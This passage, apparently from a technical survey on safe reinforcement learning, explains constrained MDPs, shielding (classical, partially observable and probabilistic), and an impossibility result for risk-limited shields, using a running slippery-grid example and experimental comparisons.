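| Efroni and colleagues, primal-dual | √K | √K | yes |
| Müller and colleagues | K^0.93 | K^0.93 | no |
| Zuo and colleagues | K^(5/6) | nearly constant | no |

Zuo and colleagues also cite two 2025 papers whose algorithms achieve √K for both strong measures. Those algorithms guarantee convergence only for an average of the policies, so a designer who deploys the last policy has no such guarantee.

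Tran and colleagues reduce the number of episodes needed for a last-iterate guarantee from about ε⁻¹⁴ to ε⁻⁶. Halving the error ε now takes 64 times as many episodes instead of 16,384 times as many. They also extend the guarantee from tabular CMDPs to linear ones, in which a fixed list of features describes each state and action, and the rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear in these features. The number of episodes then depends on the number of features, not the number of states. The guarantee doesn't cover arbitrary neural networks, because the proof requires the learner's approximation errors to stay small everywhere.

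### Staying within the budget from the first episode

All the algorithms in the table can exceed the budget while they learn. Müller and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable without further assumptions, since an agent that knows nothing about its environment can't tell that an action is unsafe before trying it.

The usual extra assumption is that the agent knows a strictly safe policy, one whose expected cost is below the budget. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs (2021)* considers an agent that knows such a policy and its cost. With high probability, none of the policies the agent uses during learning exceeds the budget. If the agent knows the cost of a strictly safe policy but not the policy itself, the total violation stays bounded rather than zero. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning (2024)* also assumes a known safe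 policy and explains that the agent would otherwise struggle to meet the constraint at the start, when it has no information.

The grid shows how a safe policy makes exploration possible. Suppose the agent knows that the long route is safe but knows nothing about the short one. Even if the short route always ends in lava, the agent can take it in a randomly chosen 10 percent of episodes and keep its overall risk within 0.1. It learns more about the floor from the falls and successes on these trips. Once it is confident that the short route's risk is at most 0.25, it can raise the share to 40 percent, and with more data the share approaches 52.6 percent. This agent assumes the worst about risk throughout, whereas the agent of Efroni and colleagues assumes the best and has to fall to correct its estimates.

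The gap between the budget and the cost of the safe policy determines how much the agent can explore. If the safe policy had a risk of 0.09, the agent could begin by trying the unknown route in only about 1 percent of episodes. The algorithms of Müller and Zuo and their colleagues also use this gap, to set the highest allowed multiplier. These algorithms don't need to be given a safe policy, but the theorems assume that one exists. In practice, someone therefore has to know at least roughly how large the gap is.

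Even an agent with zero violation in this sense can fall into the lava, because the guarantee limits only the expected cost of each policy. With a budget of 0.1, up to one training run in ten may end in the lava. A designer who can't accept any falls would have to set the budget to 0. No policy has an expected cost below 0, so none would be strictly safe, and the theorems that assume a strictly safe policy would no longer apply.

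## Shields that rule out every violation

A designer who can't accept a single fall can use a shield instead of a budget. A shield is a separate component that checks each action before the agent carries it out and blocks any that could lead to a violation. The agent keeps its ordinary reward and learning algorithm, but someone has to describe in advance what can happen after each action, though not how likely each outcome is.

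In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield from a safety formula and an abstraction of the environment. They translate the formula into an automaton, combine the automaton with the abstraction, and treat the result as a game in which the environment can produce the worst outcome every time.

### The abstraction

The abstraction lists every possible outcome of each action. On the example grid, only the two moves to the right along the bottom row have two outcomes, the intended cell and lava. The list contains no probabilities, so it is the same whether the agent slips on one move in ten or one in a million.

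The designer's model can leave out anything that doesn't matter for safety. For "always not lava", three abstract states are enough: the bottom row, the other cells and the lava. The same abstraction would work for a bottom row of a thousand cells. Koenighofer and colleagues suggest dropping the temperature and the destination from the model of a delivery drone. Designers can therefore often compute a shield even when the full problem is too large to solve by planning.

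The abstraction must include every outcome that can occur. It may also include outcomes that never occur, but these can make the shield stricter than necessary. Formally, the abstraction is an automaton that reads actions and labels and must accept every run the environment can produce.

### The safety game

The agent and the environment play a game on the product of the abstraction and the formula's automaton. In each round, the agent picks an action and the environment picks one of the outcomes the abstraction lists for that action. The agent loses if the automaton enters its "failed" state. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can avoid ever losing, whatever the environment does.

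A program finds this region by working backwards from the violations. Let D₀ be the set of failed states, and let Post(s, a) be the set of states to which action a can lead from s. The program repeats the step

D_{k+1} = D_k ∪ { s : for every action a available in s, Post(s, a) contains a state in D_k }

until no new state appears. The result is a fixed point, which means that another repetition wouldn't change it. It contains exactly the states from which the environment can force a violation, and all other states form the winning region W. The shield allows action a in state s if every state in Post(s, a) lies in W. According to Koenighofer and colleagues, the calculation takes time proportional to the size of the game.

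For "always not lava", the game has the same nine states as the grid, and D₀ contains only the lava. S stays out of D₁ because the agent can go up, and the cell between S and G stays out because the agent can go left. The remaining free cells have no dangerous moves. The calculation therefore stops after one pass, with all eight free cells in the winning region. The shield blocks both moves to the right along the bottom row because either could end in lava. It allows every other move, so the agent can still take the long route.

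More passes are needed when the danger is further ahead. Suppose the first move to the right isn't slippery, but the agent can't turn back once it is in the cell between S and G. The first pass adds this cell to the dangerous states, since its only move may end in lava. The second pass adds nothing, since an agent in S can still go up. The shield now blocks "right" in S, although that move itself can never end in lava.

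Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this kind of foresight with a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. While a valve is open, 1 to 2 litres per second flow in, and up to 1 litre per second can flow out at any time. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the controller from opening the valve above 93 litres, because up to 6 litres could flow in before the controller may close it again. When the level is too low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres. The game has 602 states, one for each combination of 100 water levels and six automaton states, plus one for violations and one for behaviour that the abstraction rules out.

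If the abstraction lists exactly the possible transitions, the winning region consists of the states whose minimal risk is 0. The shield then allows an action only if the minimal risk is still 0 after every possible outcome.

### Allowing and overruling

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. An allowing shield, or pre-shield, gives the agent a list of allowed actions. In S, this list contains only "up". An overruling shield, or post-shield, lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action if it is unsafe. If the agent chooses "right" in S, the shield replaces it with "up".

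An allowing shield needs a learning algorithm that can accept a list of forbidden actions, and some common algorithms have versions that do. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) provide software for both types of shield and point out that an overruling shield works with any algorithm but may distort what the agent learns. An overruling shield can also protect an agent that was trained without it.

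The designer of an overruling shield must choose which action replaces an unsafe one. Pranger and Könighofer list a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action, and the safe action to which the agent assigns the highest value. For continuous actions such as steering angles, Krasowski and colleagues also describe projection, which picks the safe action closest to the one the agent chose.

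The designer must also decide what the agent should learn about an action that it chose but didn't carry out. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two possibilities:

- The agent records a penalty for the rejected action. On the grid, its estimate for "right" in S falls, so it learns to avoid the move without ever touching lava.
- The agent records the reward that followed the replacement. Its estimates for "right" and "up" in S then both approach 0.531, the return of the long route, and it has no reason to prefer either.

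The second method is harmless while the shield is active, because both choices make the agent go up. Without the shield, an agent that breaks the tie by choosing "right" falls into the lava with probability 0.1 on its first move. The penalty doesn't guarantee a safe final policy either, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield in place after training with either method. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend assigning the reward to the action the agent actually carried out.

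The agent can reduce the interference by submitting a ranked list of actions instead of a single action. The shield then carries out the highest-ranked safe action, and chooses an action itself only if every action on the list is unsafe. The agent can also learn faster, because it can update its estimates for several actions after a single move.

### Convergence

The usual convergence proofs still hold with a shield. The shield and the environment together form another MDP, in which the unsafe actions are missing or have the same effect as their replacements. Any algorithm that converges on every MDP therefore converges on this one.

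The argument requires that the shield's rule for replacing actions stay the same throughout training, although the rule may be random. If the shield replaced "right" in S with "up" for the first thousand episodes and with something else afterwards, "right" would have no fixed value for the agent to learn.

The agent must also observe the shield's state if the shield has memory. In one experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, a robot may not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. The shield has to count these steps, so it may allow the robot to stay at one moment and forbid it at the next. A robot that observes only its own location can't distinguish these situations. On our grid, the shield's decisions depend only on the current cell, and the agent can learn as if the slippery moves didn't exist.

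The agent converges to the best policy that the shield allows, which may have a lower return than the best policy overall. On the grid, the shielded agent learns the long route, although the short route has a higher return.

### Two guarantees and what they assume

The main guarantee is that no run violates the safety formula, from the first training step onwards. This holds because the agent starts in the winning region, where every state has at least one allowed action, and no outcome of an allowed action leads out of the region. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent learns or how well. On the grid, an untrained agent that picks randomly among the available moves ends in lava in about 20 percent of runs. With the shield, it never ends in lava, and it reaches G after 36 moves on average.

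This guarantee is stronger than the zero-violation results for CMDPs, which limit only the expected cost. It also allows no probability of failure over the whole learning process.

The other guarantee is minimal interference. The shield blocks an action only if the environment could then force a violation using outcomes the abstraction allows, so it never interferes with a policy that is safe under all those outcomes. To prove that this blocking is necessary, Alshiekh and colleagues construct a second environment that fits the same abstraction and gives every allowed outcome a positive probability. In that environment, the blocked action leads to a violation with positive probability, whatever the agent does next. Since the abstraction doesn't distinguish the two environments, the shield has to block the action in both. *Towards Responsible AI (2025)* states the result in terms of the game,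 where the winning strategy that allows the most actions gives a correct shield with minimal interference.

Both guarantees hold only in environments that match the abstraction, so the game treats any outcome outside it as a win for the agent. If the designer forgets that the bottom row is slippery, the shield allows the short route, and the agent ends in lava in 19 percent of runs. An outcome outside the abstraction shows that the abstraction is wrong, but on the grid the agent is already in the lava by then.

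Listing outcomes that can't happen doesn't cause violations, but it can make the shield useless. Suppose the designer wrongly lists lava as a possible outcome of "right" in the top middle cell. The shield then blocks the risk-free long route too, so the agent can never reach G.

Like a model checker, a shield relies on correct labels. It can keep a system out of every state marked "collision", as Koenighofer and colleagues note, but it can't ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

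### A goal that the shield puts out of reach

Because the shield ignores probabilities, it treats a tiny risk like a large one. If the agent slipped only once in a million moves, the short route would earn about 0.81, with a risk of about two in a million. The shield would still force the agent to take the long route, which earns 0.531. Similarly, Koenighofer and colleagues note that if sensors rarely fail, a worst-case model still assumes they can fail every time, which may leave no useful behaviour.

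If a second wall in the cell above G closes the long route, the shield prevents the agent from ever reaching G. The agent can still avoid lava forever by staying in the left column or the top row, so the winning region still contains S, and the shield still blocks both slippery moves. But every path to G now includes those moves.

| Grid and policy | Probability of lava | Probability of reaching G |
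|---|---|---|
| Original grid, shield, long route | 0 | 1 |
| Original grid, shield, pacing | 0 | 0 |
| Second wall, shield, any policy | 0 | 0 |
| Second wall, no shield, short route | 0.19 | 0.81 |

The shield keeps the agent out of lava, but it also prevents the agent from ever reaching G. Without the shield, the agent can satisfy "(not lava) until goal" with probability up to 0.81. The construction is correct, because the shield has to enforce only "always not lava", and every shielded run satisfies that formula. A designer who would accept some risk to reach G needs a shield that also takes probabilities into account.

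If the designer adds a third wall above S, the agent can only move right from S, and S is no longer in the winning region, so no shield of this kind exists. In such cases, Koenighofer and colleagues advise lowering the safety requirement if possible.

### Why liveness is harder

The second row of the table shows a separate problem. On the original grid, the agent can reach G, but the shield doesn't stop it from pacing next to S forever, because no finite amount of pacing violates "eventually goal". Koenighofer and colleagues explain that any intervention may be premature, because the agent might have reached the goal on its own a little later.

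A shield can keep a liveness property achievable by blocking moves after which the agent could no longer satisfy it. For example, a drone should not drain its battery before it reaches its destination. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning (2025)* uses a winning region for the whole formula, including its liveness part, and allows exactly the transitions that stay inside that region. On the original grid, this rule alone wouldn't stop the pacing, because the agent can still reach G after every step.

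Avoiding dead ends is enough if the agent keeps trying all the allowed actions. An agent that keeps exploring at random will eventually walk the long route, though this can take arbitrarily long, and once it stops exploring it may pace forever.

Otherwise, the shield has to force the agent to make progress. One approach penalizes both violations of the property and interference, and weighs the two penalties against each other. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) develops overruling shields that enforce liveness as well as safety on policies an agent has already learned. The designer can adjust how much these shields interfere, and can add new requirements while the system is running. The paper tests them on a mobile robot benchmark. On the grid with the second wall, however, no shield can guarantee that the agent reaches G, because every route there may end in lava.

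### Experiments with the original shields

Alshiekh and colleagues used simulations to compare agents with and without their shields. In a 9×9 grid, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting walls or staying too long on a bomb. A desktop computer took 2 seconds to compute the shield. It took 0.6 seconds to compute one for a 15×9 grid with a moving opponent.

Only the unshielded robots received negative rewards in these grids, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. Increasing the penalty for violations didn't replace the shield, because the unshielded robot then failed to reach the highest score on the smaller grid. On the larger grid, only the robot that submitted a ranking of three actions and received no penalty for rejected ones found the best path. The other shielded robots settled on worse paths.

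The other experiments used more varied tasks:

- **Driving:** A simulated car had to circle a block without hitting a wall, using a neural network to choose its heading. The shield received only a coarse signal about which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.
- **Seaquest:** In this Atari game, the agent controls a submarine and sees only the screen. The shield read the depth, the oxygen supply and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. It prevented all violations of two rules about surfacing but didn't change the agent's performance.
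- **Water tank:** Agents with and without a shield both learned an optimal policy, but the shielded ones needed much less time.

The later conference version also includes a game similar to Pacman on an 18×5 grid. Alshiekh and colleagues computed the shield in less than 7 seconds, and the shielded agent cleared the maze from the first episode.

The absence of violations follows from the proof when the abstraction is correct. The abstraction was exact for the two grid worlds, so those experiments don't test what happens when a designer gets it wrong. Overall, the experiments mainly add evidence about learning, which was usually faster with a shield and no worse in Seaquest.

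Koenighofer and colleagues warn that an agent may need to experience unsafe states to understand its task, and that a strict shield can prevent it from finding good policies. In one of their demonstrations, wind could push a drone off course with probability 0.05 in each cell. A shield that allowed no risk sent the drone all the way around a building, and the drone's final reward was lower than with shields that allowed a small risk.

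Shields have become easier to compute and connect to an agent, but they still require a model of the environment. Pranger and Könighofer's software generates this model automatically for a family of grid worlds. For other environments, the user has to write the model and a function that translates the agent's observations into the model's states. The software lists every state explicitly, which limits it to small models.

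### When the agent can't see where it is

The shields so far have had access to the current state. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2023), Carr, Jansen and colleagues study agents that receive only incomplete observations. They model this situation as a partially observable MDP (POMDP).

Their shield tracks the belief support, which is the set of states the agent might be in. It updates this set after each action and observation. This requires knowing which transitions and observations are possible, but not their probabilities.

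Suppose the agent on our grid can't see its position and knows only that it starts in S or in the top left corner. A move against the edge of the grid leaves it where it is. The shield must block "right", because the agent may be in S, where "right" can lead to lava. After one move up, the agent is either above S or still in the corner. "Right" can't lead to lava from either cell, so the shield allows it.

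The shield accepts no risk, so a 1 percent chance of being in S blocks the move just as a 99 percent chance does. It therefore needs only the belief support, which is the set of states the agent might be in, and not their probabilities. This makes the problem finite, because the nine states have infinitely many probability distributions but only 511 possible belief supports. The number of supports still grows exponentially with the number of states. Deciding whether a safe policy exists is EXPTIME-complete for the requirements that Carr and colleagues consider, so the hardest cases take exponential time. For their test problems, they computed each shield within a few minutes.

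These requirements specify states to avoid and states to reach with probability 1. The shield prevents violations and also keeps the agent out of dead ends. Carr and colleagues prove that a fair agent using this shield reaches its target with probability 1. An agent is fair if it takes every allowed action infinitely often in any situation that recurs infinitely often.

If a shield only has to keep the agent out of unsafe states, its model may contain transitions that don't exist, as with the original shields. If the shield must also guarantee that the agent reaches its target, the model must contain exactly the transitions that can occur. Suppose a door sometimes opens in the model but is always locked in reality. The shield may then let the agent walk into a room from which it can never reach its target.

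Carr and colleagues tested shields on six grid tasks, in which agents had to avoid obstacles or moving robots, intercept an opponent, manage fuel or collect rocks. In the obstacle task, an untrained agent choosing at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield, it couldn't crash and reached the goal after about 47 steps. Reaching the goal early in training gives an agent rewards to learn from.

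The benefit was smaller in a task called Evade, where the agent must reach a goal without being caught. An agent choosing at random succeeded in about 1 percent of episodes without the shield and 8 percent with it. The shield often left every action available, and many of the collisions it prevented were very unlikely.

The researchers also gave some agents the belief support without a shield. This often helped them learn, but it didn't make them safe, because an agent that knows where it might be still doesn't know what an action will lead to.

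### Removing the shield after training

An agent trained behind a shield hasn't necessarily learned to be safe. Suppose the agent on our grid learns from a list of allowed actions, and all its estimates start at 1. It never tries "right" in S, so its estimate for that action stays at 1, while its estimate for "up" falls to 0.531. If the designer removes the shield, the agent immediately goes right.

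Carr and colleagues measured this effect by switching off the shield after 1,000 episodes. In another version, they applied the shield with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0, so the agent occasionally experienced the penalty for an unsafe action while the shield still prevented most unsafe actions. The table gives the number of violations over 5,000 episodes for REINFORCE, a standard learning algorithm, averaged over the six tasks. An episode can contain at most one violation.

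| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden removal | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual removal | 27 | 5 |

When the shield was removed gradually, the agent kept most of the safety and nearly all of the reward it had with the shield. Gradual removal depends on a reward that discourages violations. On our grid, an agent rewarded only for reaching G would eventually discover that the short route earns more, however slowly the designer removed the shield. With a penalty of 1 for lava, the long route has the higher return, so the agent could learn to keep using it.

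Even removing the shield gradually gives up the formal guarantee. Carr and colleagues suggest gradual removal when a shield is too cautious, for example when entering a forbidden state would be unfortunate but not dangerous.

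## Limits on the risk of each action

On the grid with the second wall, a classical shield keeps the agent from ever reaching G, no matter how rarely the agent slips. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) proposed a shield that accepts small risks. It uses a model with transition probabilities to calculate the risk of each action, and blocks those that are too risky. This shield is more permissive than a classical one, but limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the risk of the whole run.

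### Two rules for blocking an action

Let m(s) be the minimal risk of state s, which is 1 in the lava. The risk of an action is the probability of a violation if the agent takes this action now and acts as safely as possible from then on:

risk(s, a) = Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) m(s′).

The relative rule, which Jansen and colleagues use, compares this number with the risk of the safest action available in the same state. The shield allows action a if

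δ × risk(s, a) ≤ min_b risk(s, b),

where b ranges over the available actions and δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, the agent may take any action that is at most twice as risky as the safest one. With δ = 1, only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing.

The absolute rule uses a fixed threshold λ and allows action a if

risk(s, a) ≤ λ.

If no action meets the threshold, the shield allows the least risky ones, so that the agent still has a move.

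Jansen and colleagues chose a relative rule because sometimes every action is dangerous but one is much less dangerous than the others. Their shield never blocks the safest action, so the agent always has an action available and the lowest risk it can achieve is unchanged.

The table applies the definition to the bottom row of the grid. The last column is for a grid with a wall in the cell above S, where the agent has to start with a slippery move and no classical shield exists.

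| Action | Risk on the original grid | Risk with a wall above S |
|---|---|---|
| up in S | 0 | not available |
| right in S | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| left between S and G | 0 | 0.19 |
| right between S and G | 0.1 | 0.1 |

On the original grid, the safest action in every cell has a risk of 0. The relative rule then requires δ × risk(s, a) ≤ 0, which only risk-free actions satisfy, however small the positive δ is. The relative shield therefore blocks both moves to the right, as the classical shield does, and would still block them if the slip probability were one in a million. It can allow actions other than the safest only in states where every action carries some risk.

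The absolute rule with λ = 0.1 allows both moves to the right. With any lower threshold, it blocks both.

### Where the probabilities come from

Jansen and colleagues designed their shield for an agent that shares a network of corridors with other moving agents, such as the ghosts in Pac-Man or the transporters in a factory. They observe these other agents in small mazes and count how often each one takes each turn, given roughly where the controlled agent is (near or far, north or south). They divide the counts by their total to get a probability for each turn, and use these probabilities in larger mazes too.

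The shield's model contains only the positions of all the agents and whose turn it is. It leaves out which rewards the agent has already collected, because this doesn't affect collisions. Leaving them out saves a great deal of computation. In a maze with 40 items to collect, tracking them would multiply the number of states by 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. In the experiments, the reduced models were at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full ones.

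A model checker calculates the risk of every action before training starts. The shield looks up these risks in a table, so the designer can change δ while the agent is running. In Pac-Man and in a simulated warehouse with service robots, the shielded agents learned in orders of magnitude fewer episodes and committed fewer violations than unshielded ones. However, the table is wrong if a ghost behaves differently in the large maze.

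### Small risks add up

Suppose the designer of the original grid wants to keep the risk of a run within 0.1 and so sets the absolute threshold to 0.1. In S, going right has a risk of exactly 0.1, because an agent that gets across can still turn back and walk around the wall. The shield allows the move. Between S and G, an agent that has survived the first move faces a risk of 0.1 if it goes right again, and the shield allows that too. The total risk of this short route is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

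The risk can be much higher for an agent that shuttles between S and the next cell, even though the shield allows each of its moves. The probability that this agent has ended in lava is 0.52 after seven trips and 0.90 after 22 trips. If it never stops, the probability is 1.

The calculation assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible after the current move, but nothing makes the agent do so. The shield repeats this assumption at the next move and does not count the risk the agent has already taken.

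The relative rule has the same weakness where the minimal risk is positive. With a wall above S, the safest policy is to go right twice, with a risk of 0.19. Between S and G, going left has a risk of 0.19 and going right has a risk of 0.1. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows the agent to go left, since half of 0.19 is less than 0.1. The agent can therefore go back and forth until it falls into the lava.

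A single action can also break the limit. If the safest action has a risk of 0.1 and another has a risk of 0.15, the relative shield with δ = 0.5 allows the second action, even if the limit is 0.1. In other models, the relative shield is too strict. Suppose the agent chooses once between a risk-free action and one with a risk of 0.1, and nothing else can go wrong. Every policy then respects a limit of 0.1, but the shield blocks the second action. Heck and colleagues prove that, for every risk limit and every δ strictly between 0 and 1, the relative shield fails in each of these ways in some models.

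To see how a designer could choose a threshold that does protect the whole run, it helps to split up the total risk. An action adds risk(s, a) − m(s), the difference between its own risk and the minimal risk of the state. The total risk of a policy is the minimal risk at the start plus everything its actions add, weighted by how likely the agent is to get that far. Under the absolute rule, no allowed action adds more than λ, so over n moves the total risk is at most

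m(start) + nλ.

A threshold of about 0.017 per move is therefore enough to keep the total risk of a six-move run on the original grid within a limit of 0.1. But this threshold blocks both slippery moves, so the agent can make only the moves that the classical shield allows. The threshold is this low because it is calculated as if every move carried the maximum permitted risk, although most moves on the grid carry none.

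### An impossibility theorem

A better shield would remember how much risk the agent has already taken. Heck and colleagues allow for this by letting a shield use the whole history of the run, including the probabilities with which the agent chose its earlier actions. They then ask for two properties:

- **Safety:** whatever policy the agent follows, its risk with the shield stays within the limit.
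- **Permissiveness:** if a policy already stays within the limit, the shield never changes any of its choices.

The classical shield of Alshiekh and colleagues has both properties when the limit is 0. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model in which no shield has both.

The proof for a limit of 0.5 uses a model with five states: a start, two rooms, a good final state and a bad one. From the start, the agent moves at random to room 1 or room 2, with probability 0.5 each. In either room, the agent can take a safe action, which leads to the good state, or a risky action, which always leads to the bad state.

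| Action in room 1 | Action in room 2 | Probability of the bad state | Within the limit of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 0 | yes |
| risky | safe | 0.5 | yes |
| safe | risky | 0.5 | yes |
| risky | risky | 1 | no |

A permissive shield cannot interfere with the policy in the second row, so it must allow the risky action in room 1. Because of the third row, it must also allow the risky action in room 2. But then it never interferes with the policy in the last row, which always ends in the bad state.

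More memory can't solve this, because a run visits only one of the rooms. When the agent is in room 1, the shield's decision would have to depend on what the agent would have done in room 2. The risk limit applies to all the runs a policy could produce, taken together, but the shield observes only one. With a limit of 0, every possible run has to be safe, so the shield can check each run separately.

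Adding a random step at the start adapts the example to other limits. With a limit of 0.1, for example, this step could lead to the bad state with probability 0.05, to the good state with probability 0.85, and to the choice between the rooms with probability 0.1. One risky action then brings the total probability of reaching the bad state to 0.1, and two bring it to 0.15.

We can find the same conflict on the original grid with a limit of 0.1. Three policies all begin with a fair coin toss in S, and go right on heads and up on tails:

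| Policy | On heads, after the first move | On tails, after the first move | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | go right again to G | take the long route | 0.095 |
| B | turn back and take the long route | return to S, go right once, turn back and take the long route | 0.1 |
| C | as in policy A | as in policy B | 0.145 |

Policies A and B stay within the limit, so a permissive shield must allow every choice they make. Policy C makes only choices that A or B makes in the same situation, so the shield allows C too.

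The theorem applies to shields that work for any agent and whose only information about the agent's policy comes from the choices it makes. A designer can avoid the conflict by having the agent commit in advance to how much risk it will take after each possible outcome, and by storing the remaining risk budget as part of the state.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

If a shield can't have both properties, it can keep one and weaken the other. The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on all the paths it didn't take. It keeps a running total of the risk added on the present path:

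incurred risk = Σ_k Pr(h_k) [risk(s_k, d_k) − m(s_k)].

Here h_k is the history up to step k, Pr(h_k) is the probability that the agent follows it, and d_k gives the probability of each possible next action. The risk of d_k is the average risk of those actions. The shield allows the choice if the total including this choice is at most the limit minus m(start). Otherwise, the agent may take only the safest actions.

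On the original grid, this stops the shuttling agent. Its first move to the right brings the total to 0.1, which is just within the limit. A second slippery move would add 0.9 × 0.1 and bring the total to 0.19, so the shield blocks it, whether the agent tries to go on to G or has returned to S for another trip.

The optimistic shield still allows policy C. The coin toss adds 0.05 to the risk. On heads, the second move to the right adds 0.45 × 0.1, bringing the total to 0.095. On tails, the later move to the right adds 0.5 × 0.1, bringing the total to 0.1. Neither path exceeds the limit, but the policy's risk over both paths is 0.145. In the model with two rooms, the shield even allows the policy that always ends in the bad state. It never interferes with a safe policy, but for an unsafe one it guarantees only that the choices along any single path could have come from a safe policy.

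The pessimistic shield assumes the opposite, that the agent would have taken the greatest possible risk everywhere else. It starts from the highest risk any policy could have and tracks how much the agent's safer choices have lowered it. The agent may take only the safest actions until this worst-case risk is down to the limit.

On the original grid, the worst-case risk is 1 in every free cell except G, because an agent anywhere else can always go back and shuttle until it falls. An agent with a limit of 0.1 must therefore first reduce this risk by 0.9, and only entering G reduces it at all. For ordinary policies, the pessimistic shield thus blocks the same moves as the classical one.

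An odd exception arises if the agent walks around to the cell above G, then goes down with probability 0.95 and turns back with probability 0.05. If it turns back, the shield allows it to do anything, because the total risk is only 0.05 even if every run that turns back ends in lava.

The pessimistic shield makes every policy safe. Its guarantee on interference is weaker, since it blocks a choice only if an unsafe policy could have made the same choices so far. Both shields need little computation at run time because each uses only a running total and the precomputed risks.

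### Saturated shields

Between these extremes, some safe shields allow as much as possible. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if it can't allow another policy without becoming unsafe.

In the model with two rooms, one saturated shield allows the risky action in room 1 and blocks it in room 2, and another does the reverse. A third could allow the agent to choose the risky action with probability up to 0.5 in each room. None of these is better than the others in general, since each allows safe policies that the others block. A designer therefore cannot choose a shield that allows every safe policy, and must decide which ones matter.

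Heck and colleagues prove that every finite MDP has a saturated shield, but the proof doesn't provide an algorithm for finding one. They therefore build safe shields step by step from a log of what an agent has done:

1. Start with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take the next choice from the log, together with the history that led to it, and add both to what the shield allows.
3. Calculate the highest risk of any policy that the enlarged shield would allow.
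4. Keep the addition if this risk is within the limit, and discard it otherwise.

The shield is safe after every step and approaches a saturated shield as the log grows. The result depends heavily on the order of the log, because an early addition can use up allowed risk that a more useful addition would have needed later.

In the grid, this can lead to a lower expected return than taking no risk at all. Suppose the log comes from an agent that always takes the short route. The first entry, going right in S, raises the highest allowed risk to 0.1, so the shield keeps it. The second entry would raise it to 0.19, so the shield discards it. From then on, the agent makes one slippery move, has to turn back, and then takes the long route. Its risk is 0.1 and its expected return is 0.387, compared with 0.531 for an agent that takes the long route from the start, without risk. If the log comes from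 the agent that tosses a coin between the two routes, the shield keeps all its choices, and the expected return is 0.594.

Another version of the shield works without a log collected beforehand. It starts out strict, and after each episode it adds the choices the agent tried. It blocks a risky choice the first time the agent tries it, and allows it from the next episode on if the enlarged shield is still safe.

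The shield must update only after the episode ends. If it updated after every move, an agent in room 1 could try the risky action, and the shield would calculate that allowing it there is safe. The same would happen if chance took the agent to room 2 instead. The agent would then end in the bad state every time, even though the shield was safe after each update.

### How the shields compare in experiments

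Heck and colleagues tested their shields on four models. The smallest is a corridor of 15 cells with a slippery floor and a pit. In two larger grids, 13×8 and 21×15, a drone makes deliveries among obstacles and other drones. The fourth model is a power management system that should serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. For each model, they used a greedy agent that ignores safety, a timid one trained to prefer safe choices, and a third that acts at random.

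They also included the relative rule and an additive variant, which uses the difference between an action's risk and the minimal risk instead of their ratio. When the minimal risk is 0, the additive variant is the same as an absolute threshold. In all four models, a risk-free policy exists from the start, and the relative shield behaved just like the classical one.

Each entry in the table gives the greedy agent's probability of reaching a bad state, followed by the share of its choices that the shield allowed.

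| Shield | Small drone grid, limit 0.2 | Power management, limit 0.05 | Large drone grid, limit 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.240 / 100% | 0.479 / 100% | 0.912 / 100% |
| classical | 0.000 / 21% | 0.000 / 77% | 0.000 / 16% |
| additive threshold | 0.240 / 100% | 0.479 / 100% | 0.139 / 92% |
| optimistic | 0.242 / 100% | 0.161 / 100% | 0.586 / 97% |
| pessimistic | 0.000 / 21% | 0.000 / 77% | 0.000 / 16% |
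| updated after each episode | 0.160 / 54% | 0.047 / 84% | 0.197 / 73% |
| built from a log | 0.200 / 66% | 0.050 / 85% | 0.200 / 74% |

The values for the optimistic shield and the shield updated after each episode come from simulations, so a shielded agent can appear slightly riskier than an unshielded one.

On the small drone grid, the additive shield allowed every choice, and the risk stayed at 0.240, above the limit. The shield built from a log kept the risk at 0.200 and allowed 66 percent of the choices, about three times as many as the classical shield. The shield that was updated after each episode allowed 54 percent and needed no data collected in advance.

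The additive shield can outperform the shield built from a log. On the large drone grid, it was both safer and more permissive, allowing 92 percent of the choices at a risk of 0.139. But the designer can't count on such a result, because the additive shield broke the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations of model, agent and limit. In many of them, it acted either like the classical shield or like no shield at all.

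Building a shield from a log works less well for agents that rarely repeat themselves. For the random agent on the small drone grid with a limit of 0.2, the shield allowed 72 percent of the choices, no more than the classical shield. A version that uses only the current state, not the history, allowed 81 percent at a risk of 0.027, presumably because data from one run also applies to others. But for the greedy agent on the same grid, this version allowed only 24 percent.

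The log for each shield contained a million of the agent's moves, though about 40,000 were usually enough to get close to the final share of allowed choices. The constructed shields were slower than simple threshold shields, but even the slowest handled about 700 decisions per second. The constructed shields needed up to about 430 megabytes of memory, compared with less than 15 for the threshold shields. All the guarantees assume that the designer knows the MDP exactly, including its probabilities.

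### Thresholds in practice

The available software offers thresholds despite their weakness. Pranger and Könighofer's Python library TempestPy uses the absolute rule, and falls back on the least risky actions when every action exceeds the threshold. The user can also limit the calculation to a fixed number of steps, for example to block actions whose risk of a violation within the next 15 steps is above 0.05.

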